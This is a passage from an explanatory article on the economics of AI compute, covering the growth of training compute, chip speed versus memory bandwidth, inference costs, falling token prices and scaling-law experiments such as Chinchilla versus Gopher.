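of the time. For 16 groups and 16 pieces, that is 48 percent. With 64 pieces it falls to 19 percent. Newer schedules shorten the gaps by giving each group several separate slices of the network.

Meta split each matrix of Llama 3.1 405B across 8 GPUs, divided the layers into 16 groups and ran 128 copies of the model, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

Faster arithmetic makes slow links a bigger problem. If the H100s in the example became eight times faster and NVLink stayed the same, the arithmetic would take 1.2 milliseconds and the exchanges 1.6. From the V100 to Rubin, peak 16-bit matrix speed rose 32-fold, while link speed between neighbouring GPUs rose 12-fold, from 300 to 3,600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA partly compensates by linking 72 GPUs at full speed, up from eight in earlier servers.

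*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI chips account for an average of 44 percent of the hardware and energy cost of a training run, the rest of the server for 29 percent, and the network between servers for 17 percent.

### How much of the peak do training runs reach?

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their chips' peak speed, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database of models. Chips lose the rest to slow memory, communication, idle time in the pipeline, and limits on power and heat. Failures also lengthen the runs.

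A larger cluster can be nearly as efficient as a smaller one. Meta reported that training used 43 percent of the chips' peak throughput on 8,192 H100s and 41 percent on 16,384, so doubling the number of chips reduced each chip's output by only about 5 percent.

Utilisation has improved slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year according to Epoch AI, though only 22 of the models it studied had a utilisation estimate. Estimates of training compute depend more on the utilisation researchers assume than on this trend. In its 2022 study of training compute, Epoch AI often assumed 10 percent for models without published figures. Assuming 40 percent would have made the estimates for those models four times as large.

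### Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, made the first well-known estimate of how fast training compute was growing. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing more than 11-fold a year. Their sample had only about 15 models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which used most of its compute to play against itself.

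The compute used in the largest training runs did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017. If the trend had continued, the largest run in May 2020 would have taken more than 500 times as much.

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI repeated the analysis with more than 120 models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. Before 2010 it had doubled only about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. They also described a separate group of very large models, mostly from big companies, that began around 2015 and whose compute doubled about every ten months. That group was harder to define because no natural line separates large models from ordinary ones.

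Epoch AI's 2024 update used three times as much data. Training compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Growth among the ten largest models of their time slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018, possibly because early researchers had used far less computing power than they had available and could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the two AlphaGo models are included.

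Language models started with less training compute than other kinds of AI model but caught up, as compute for the ten largest grew much faster until about the release of GPT-3. After that, it grew 5.0-fold a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval, four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. A rough check using Grok 4 gives 4.2-fold a year, since it took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 5.1 years later. Fivefold growth would have given about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by then, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to about 2025 and less certain since.

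### What produced the growth?

Training compute is the product of chip speed, the number of chips, the length of the run and utilisation. Epoch AI fitted separate exponential trends to chip speed, number of chips and run length, using models from 2018 onward that were among the ten largest of their time. The ranges in the table span the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 random resamples.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth | Gain over six years |
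|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41-fold (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% | 7.9-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% | 23-fold |
| Length of run | 1.53-fold (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% | 13-fold |
| All three | 3.65-fold | 100% | About 2,300-fold |

The factors multiply, so their shares have to come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For chip speed the calculation is

ln(1.41) ÷ [ln(1.41) + ln(1.69) + ln(1.53)] = 0.344 ÷ 1.294 ≈ 27%.

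The three rates multiply to 3.65, which is lower than the 4.17-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models. Many models lack data on at least one factor, so each trend uses a somewhat different set. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct figure. Over six years, the lower rate compounds to about 2,300-fold and the directly measured rate to about 5,300-fold, so the shares are more reliable than the total.

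The shares are fairly stable under other analysis choices. The number of chips contributes 48 percent when the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to about 1.6-fold a year. If utilisation were added as a fourth factor, it would contribute about 7 percent.

Data on clusters suggest a larger role for chip speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in the leading systems from 2019 to early 2025, the number of chips and the 16-bit speed per chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If training runs on these systems also became 1.4 times longer each year, chip speed and the number of chips would each account for 37 percent of the growth in training compute. Leading clusters use the newest chips, while some large models in Epoch AI's sample may have been trained on older ones.

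### How much of this was FP32?

Epoch AI's account of the decomposition does not specify the number format behind its chip speeds, but their growth rate suggests a 16-bit format. The V100 was the standard NVIDIA chip for large training runs in 2018, and the H100 was in 2024. Between them, peak 16-bit speed on tensor cores rose from 125 to 990 TFLOP/s, or 1.41-fold a year, while FP32 vector performance rose from 15.7 to 67 TFLOP/s, or 1.27-fold a year. The growth rate in the decomposition matches the 16-bit figure, though this could be a coincidence, since the sample also includes Google's chips.

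The decomposition's figures probably describe 16-bit speed, or something close to it, for most of the period. When Epoch AI estimates a model's total compute from its hardware, it uses the peak speed of the format the developer trained in, and it assumes FP32 for most models before 2019. If the decomposition worked the same way, a switch from FP32 on V100s to 16 bits on H100s would appear as a 63-fold gain, or a doubling every year, which is far above the reported rate.

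FP32 speed among AI chips in general grew 1.28-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Putting this in place of 1.41 and leaving the total unchanged gives

ln(1.28) ÷ ln(3.65) = 0.247 ÷ 1.294 ≈ 19%.

FP32 vector performance would thus explain about a fifth of the growth in training compute, or a factor of 4.4 in the 2,300-fold gain over six years. Tensor cores and shorter number formats would account for the other 8 percentage points of the share due to chip speed. The estimate of a fifth may be too high for recent years, because the FP32 vector performance of NVIDIA's flagships grew only about 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, its share would be below 5 percent.

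Starting in 2018 with 16-bit speeds also leaves out the biggest single jump, the eightfold step from the V100's general-purpose cores to its tensor cores. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, lower-precision formats reduced the power needed for a given amount of training eightfold over ten years, and other improvements in hardware efficiency reduced it 12-fold. Developers got these gains gradually after the chips came out. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each took three to four years to spread.

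In totals of training compute, an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, so part of the fivefold annual growth consists of less precise operations, which chips can perform faster.

### Did better chips pay for the bigger clusters?

A share of about a quarter may understate what faster chips did. If a chip does more work per dollar, training a given model becomes cheaper, and projects that would have been too expensive become worth funding. Better chips would then also have caused some of the growth in cluster size.

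One way to test this is to split training compute into money and what the money buys:

training compute = spending × compute per dollar.

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76 percent of the combined growth and performance per dollar for 24 percent, so counting gains in performance per dollar does not raise the chips' share. Flagship chips became more expensive as they became faster, and developers could build bigger clusters mainly because they spent more.

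The close match is partly coincidence. The figure for compute growth covers the years since 2020, while the figure for performance per dollar covers only 2023 to 2025, when Blackwell caused a sudden improvement. The dashboard gives no dates for the growth in costs.

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out and found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They counted only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year because better ones appear, so a three-month run uses up about 8 percent of the cluster's initial value. On this basis, they estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average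 but grow at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and costs grew 2.4-fold, each dollar bought 1.75 times as much compute as the year before. That gain would account for 39 percent of the growth in compute, though the uncertainty in costs alone gives a range of 26 to 52 percent. The 1.75-fold gain is well above the 1.38-fold yearly gain that Cottier and colleagues assume for chips at 32-bit precision. They note that their rate leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats. Those formats and better utilisation probably explain much of the difference.

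By this accounting, better value for money contributed between a quarter and a half of the growth. But spending itself depended on what the chips could do, which this split leaves out. If GPUs had stopped improving with the V100, Meta would have needed about 130,000 of them to train Llama 3.1 405B in 67 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. That is eight times as many chips as it used, and they would have drawn 39 megawatts instead of 11. Without tensor cores, in FP32, the same run would have taken about a million V100s and more than 300 megawatts. Clusters that large would also have lost more time to communication and failures. Meta might have paid for 130,000 V100s, but it is very unlikely to have paid for a million.

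*Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, which produces more capable systems, which attract users and more investment. In such a cycle, faster chips contribute to the growth in spending, which in turn contributes to faster chips because NVIDIA's sales to AI developers finance the next generation. Their contributions therefore can't be separated into shares. The chips' contribution could reasonably be larger than a quarter, but nobody has measured by how much.

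Fast chips also help with the work before a final training run, when developers try out ideas on smaller models and some attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues assumed that, for the four models they studied most closely, all of development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The largest company-owned clusters from 2019 to 2025 likewise had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs.

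### Two limits on further growth

#### The length of a run

Training runs cannot keep getting longer for economic reasons. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early gives a longer run but ties the developer to older chips and methods. If progress raises the value of a day's training at a rate g per year, the result of a run of length T is proportional to

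T × e^(−gT),

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 percent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Progress in methods is the main reason to keep training runs short. If only hardware improved, the best length would be more than three years. Faster progress in chips also makes long runs slightly less attractive, and the best length falls to eight months if performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year.

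The training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace it will reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by using several sites at once. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

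#### The supply of chips

Chip production limits how far developers can scale up training runs, because a developer can increase its computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by using a larger share of that supply. The same analysis found that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's stock of NVIDIA chips, at 2.3-fold.

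Leading AI developers still have room to increase their share of the world's computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies' combined compute grew fourfold a year from a 20 percent share while the world's total tripled each year, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. They would run out of room sooner if several other developers grew as quickly.

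The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, at the start of the boom, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Single sites have grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. But the largest data centre does not necessarily host the largest training run. The current record holder, Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, but four companies share it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

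Once the largest developers have taken up the spare supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, total investment in AI chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, would then have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth. If investment stayed flat, the total stock of compute would still grow for years as new chips arrived, but the capacity added each year would rise only as fast as performance per dollar, recently about 1.5-fold a year.

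## How much does chip speed matter when a model is used?

An H100 can hold a language model with 70 billion parameters if each parameter takes up 8 bits. Its tensor cores are fast enough to do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second, but a single user would get only about 48. For every new token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory, and faster arithmetic doesn't reduce the time this takes.

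Running a trained model, called inference, now takes up a large share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and development, which includes training.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, as in training, because they are available from the start. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

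Processing a prompt and generating a reply both take about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. But the chip reads each parameter from memory once for a whole 2,000-token prompt and uses it 2,000 times, while generating text for a single user requires reading each parameter again for every token.

Engineers describe this difference as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model then gives the highest speed a chip can reach:

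attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a sloping line that turns flat at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof. The H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and an 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, so its line flattens at 1,979 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 590 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits speed below that intensity, and the chip's peak arithmetic rate limits it above.

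For the 70-billion-parameter model, generating a token takes 140 billion operations and moves 70 billion bytes, an intensity of 2. The H100 can therefore reach only 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3 percent of its 8-bit peak. The two limits on the number of tokens per second are

memory: 3.35 × 10^12 ÷ (70 × 10^9) ≈ 48,
arithmetic: 1,979 × 10^12 ÷ (140 × 10^9) ≈ 14,000.

Even the general-purpose cores, at their FP32 peak of 67 TFLOP/s, could compute about 480 tokens a second, ten times what the memory allows, so neither FP32 speed nor tensor-core speed matters much for a single user. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would double the speed to 96 tokens a second.

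The 2,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 4,000 operations per byte, far to the right of the roofline's corner. Processing it takes 0.14 seconds at peak speed, and a chip with twice the 8-bit performance and enough bandwidth would take half as long. Generating a 500-token answer, however, takes more than ten seconds.

Tensor parallelism speeds up generation because each GPU reads only part of the parameters, but the GPUs must also exchange data in every layer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the number of GPUs beyond which these exchanges add more time than the faster reading saves. Under its assumptions of four exchanges per layer and a one-microsecond delay between neighbouring chips, an 80-layer model of this size runs fastest on about 16 H100s, at roughly 310 tokens a second.

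### Serving many users at once

Companies can use much more of a chip's arithmetic by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at the same time. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's latest token. In Erdil's simplest formula, which covers one GPU and short texts, a step that gives each user one token takes

the longer of (bytes per parameter × N ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × N × users ÷ peak FLOP/s).

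The first term doesn't depend on the number of users, so adding users costs nothing until the second term catches up. That happens at

users = bytes per parameter × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth),

or about 295 for the H100 in 8 bits. Each of them would still get 48 tokens a second, and together they would get 14,000. At the rental price of $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, a million tokens would cost $11.60 with one user and 4 cents with 295.

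Real systems don't get this close, mainly because of the KV cache. For every token it has read or written, a model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, called keys and values, so that the attention step doesn't have to calculate them again. Llama 3 70B, a model by Meta, has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. In 8 bits, one token of context takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 ≈ 164,000 bytes,

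and a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The parameters fill 70 of them, which leaves room for seven such conversations instead of 295. The chip also has to read every user's cache at each step, and unlike the parameters, the caches can't be shared between different conversations.

Comparing the H200 with the H100 shows how much memory matters, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200 has more and faster memory, with 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The table uses the same calculation for both chips and ignores the memory that software needs for other purposes.

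| Chip | Users with 8,000 tokens each | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 | 42 | about 300 |
| H200 | 54 | 34 | about 1,800 |

The H200 produces six times as many tokens, even though its peak number of operations per second is no higher. Both chips would do better with shorter texts. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* reports that eight H200s running the older Llama 2 70B produced 31,383 tokens a second. That is about 3,900 per chip, or 28 percent of what the chip's peak arithmetic speed would allow.

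Large batches also make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 for each user. Nine out of ten users saw their first token within 0.2 seconds in the first case and within 9.2 seconds in the second. A company that wants a responsive product therefore has to leave some of its chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

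### When arithmetic becomes the limit again

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a more realistic case: Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In 4 bits the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read them in 0.87 milliseconds. Reading the prompts uses mostly arithmetic and writing the answers uses mostly bandwidth, so the software overlaps the two, starting on new prompts while it generates text for earlier ones. For a batch of B requests, the totals are roughly

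arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds,
memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

Serving more requests at once increases the rack's total tokens per second until arithmetic becomes the limit, at about 870 requests. Further requests only slow everyone down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, this happens at 130 requests, because the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention step grows with the square of the input's length.

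So peak arithmetic speed matters to a company with many users, specifically low-precision speed on the tensor cores. Epoch AI's calculation uses 4-bit and 8-bit peaks and does not include FP32 vector performance.

The formulas overestimate speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of communication delays between GPUs. The estimate for the rack fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

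When memory traffic limits speed, the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, and two techniques use it to reduce that traffic. The first shrinks the cache. Kimi K2.6 compresses its keys and values to about 35,000 bytes per token, a fifth as much as Llama 3 70B, even though it has 14 times as many parameters. This makes the attention step take several times as many operations during generation. The second is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess means the large model has to read its parameters one fewer time. Epoch AI estimates the gain at a factor of 3 for generation alone and 1.6 to 2 for whole requests.

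### How far memory has fallen behind

Computer engineers have worried for decades about a "memory wall", the point at which processors are so much faster than their memory that more speed doesn't help. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years, while their measure of FP32 performance doubled every 1.67 years. At those rates, memory improves about eightfold in ten years and arithmetic speed about 63-fold, so a program must do about eight times as many calculations per byte it moves from memory to keep the chip busy. Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI hardware had found that memory improved even more slowly, doubling about every four years.

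Bandwidth would have grown even more slowly without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which NVIDIA first used in a data-centre GPU with the P100 in 2016. HBM is made of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and connect to it through thousands of wires.

The apparent gap between chip speed and memory bandwidth depends on the number format, since the 1.67-year figure includes TF32. From the V100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 24-fold, from 0.9 to 22 terabytes per second. Peak 16-bit speed on tensor cores rose 32-fold, so memory fell slightly behind. FP32 vector performance rose only eightfold, so a program that uses only the general-purpose cores has more bandwidth per operation on a Rubin than on a V100.

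The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's recent flagship chips has also grown faster than the long-run trend of doubling every 3.3 years. At that rate, bandwidth would have risen from the V100's level to about 6 terabytes per second by 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the world's chips now grows 4.1-fold a year and their total computing power 3.4-fold.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

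Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to inference, so Epoch AI introduced an alternative index on 9 November 2026. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many tokens a chip can deliver on a fixed set of tasks and expresses the result as a multiple of the figure for NVIDIA's GB300. The tasks represent the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a job over many steps and build up long contexts as they go.

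Nexithon Technologies relays a comparison in which a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for agentic inference. Part of the reason is the number of chips that work together. GB300s in groups of 72 have 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of chips of the same generation in groups of eight.

The memory available for caches goes a long way towards explaining such a large ratio. Take a trillion-parameter model stored in 4 bits, which fills 500 gigabytes:

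- Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes between them. After loading the model, each has 17.5 gigabytes left for users' caches. At every step, each GPU has to read its 62.5-gigabyte share of the parameters, which takes 19 milliseconds.
- A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes. Each GPU has about 280 gigabytes left, 16 times as much. Its share of the parameters is only 7 gigabytes, and reading it takes less than a millisecond.

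The GB300 can therefore serve many more users at once, and only then does its faster arithmetic become useful.

On 18 November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with data on chip sales. It found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity can grow faster than computing power even if memory is the bottleneck and has improved more slowly than arithmetic, because that long-run trend describes the memory of single chips, and larger groups of chips also score higher on the index. The mix of hardware changed during the year. By the ratios above, a GB300 has ten times as much inference capacity per unit of 8-bit speed as an H100. If chips like it had made up 30 percent of the world's computing power at the start of the year and 62 percent at the end, capacity would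 have grown 1.8 times as much as computing power, which matches Li's result.

This also means the 4.6-fold rate is unlikely to last. The mix will stop changing much once large racks make up most of the stock. In Epoch AI's model from May, which assumes every chip is already in a rack of 72, inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the same pace as computing power.

The index is a model, and measured results differ a lot from it. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which a B200 running DeepSeek R1 generated 941 tokens a second in a server of eight and 4,130 in a rack of 72. The rack was therefore 4.4 times as fast per chip, while Epoch AI's figure is 1.9 times for a later version of the chip and different tasks. Software can matter even more. Three changes to an open-source program raised the speed of AMD's MI355X on one model from 192 to 3,660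 tokens a second between February and May 2026.

Manufacturers' own comparisons need particular care. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt on a Vera Rubin rack as on a GB300 rack. But Rubin has only about 3.5 times the 8-bit speed and 2.75 times the bandwidth, and it draws more power. The 30-fold gain probably occurs at an output speed that the GB300 rack can provide to very few users.

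### What cheaper inference made feasible

#### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems. On the single H100 from the first example, an answer of 300 tokens takes six seconds, and one with 30,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than ten minutes. Generating each token requires reading the parameters again, so long reasoning depends on the part of inference that faster arithmetic helps least. The reasoning tokens also fill the cache, which leaves room for fewer users.

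The timing suggests that new chips did not set off this development. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, when buyers had barely begun to switch from the H100's generation to Blackwell. Blackwell later made it affordable to offer such models to hundreds of millions of people. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, but the timing doesn't establish how much either one contributed.

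#### Agents

An agent calls a model repeatedly, and each call includes most of what happened before. NVIDIA, citing data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, says agentic requests use 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

Memory determines how much of this work the chips have to repeat. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each of 50 steps. If the system keeps the cache, the model processes 100,000 tokens in total. If the system discards the cache after each step, the model has to process the whole context again at the next one, for a total of about 2.5 million tokens.

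Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on eight B300 GPUs. When the caches had to fit in the GPUs' own memory, 60 percent of the prompt processing was repeated work. Moving old caches to flash storage instead of deleting them produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the size of the effect is plausible given how much text an agent would otherwise have to process again.

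Use of language models is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently doubled about every month.

#### Models that write their own training text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model generates the text it learns from, so inference becomes part of training.

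When a model with N parameters is trained on text it has generated, generating each token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, but generation can still take longer. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 can train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 940 tokens a second. The H100 in the table generates only about 300 tokens a second, so generating the text takes about three times as long as training on it. On an H200, which generates 1,800 tokens a second, generation takes about half as long as training. If a developer has the model make 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 100,000 problems, it must generate 64 billion tokens, which takes about 60,000 hours on one H100 or 10,000 on one H200.

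### Why did token prices fall?

The cost of a given level of language model performance has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a drop of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Hardware, measured by peak speed, can explain only a minority of the fall in the price of using a model. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is 17 to 25 percent of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in price, and 6 percent of a 900-fold one. The rest comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, better serving software and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* looks separately at open models, which any company can offer, to remove the effect of competition.

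But peak speed per dollar understates what new chips do for inference. A GB300 has 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100 and costs about 1.5 times as much, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times the capacity. Over the three years between the two chips, that is a 2.5-fold gain a year. It would account for 40 to 58 percent of a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in prices. This share is close to an upper limit, because it leaves out the cost of the rack around the chips, and because benchmark questions are usually much shorter than agents' contexts. So hardware probably accounts for between a sixth and a half of the fall in prices.

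Prices for individual models suggest an effect towards the lower end. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. If sellers had passed on the whole gain in chip performance per dollar, it would have fallen by a third. They may have kept the difference as profit or still been using older chips. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about half each year, so most of the decline came from new models rather than cheaper access to existing ones. Some of those new models are cheap because their developers designed them for the latest hardware, so the effect of better chips can't be fully separated from the effect of new models.

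Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimated decline of 0.73.

Zhu finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling even as tokens got cheaper, because reasoning models used ever more tokens per task. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size, and expects the shortfall to push up the price of the largest models.

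## What do controlled experiments show about compute and capability?

When researchers keep the method fixed and give a language model ten times as much training compute, the part of its error that training can remove falls by about a third. They found this by training hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

### Measuring the error

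These experiments measure a model's error by its loss. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25 percent would have a loss of 1.39.

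Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When compute was used most efficiently, loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by 11 percent. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

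"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model rather than to train on more text. With ten times the compute, it advised making the model more than five times as large but using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and several models much larger than GPT-3 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly the same amount as GPT-3.

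*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reached a different answer. The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, which understated how well models could perform after short runs. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

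One of the three methods was to fit a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

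### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates implied that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
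| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Natural Questions (facts, after five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also needs only a quarter as much compute per token to run.

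The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of the same text sources. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the optimiser alone improved both the loss and the results on tasks. They had only these two runs at large scale, so the split of compute between model size and data probably explains most, but not all, of Chinchilla's lead.

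### Correcting the constants

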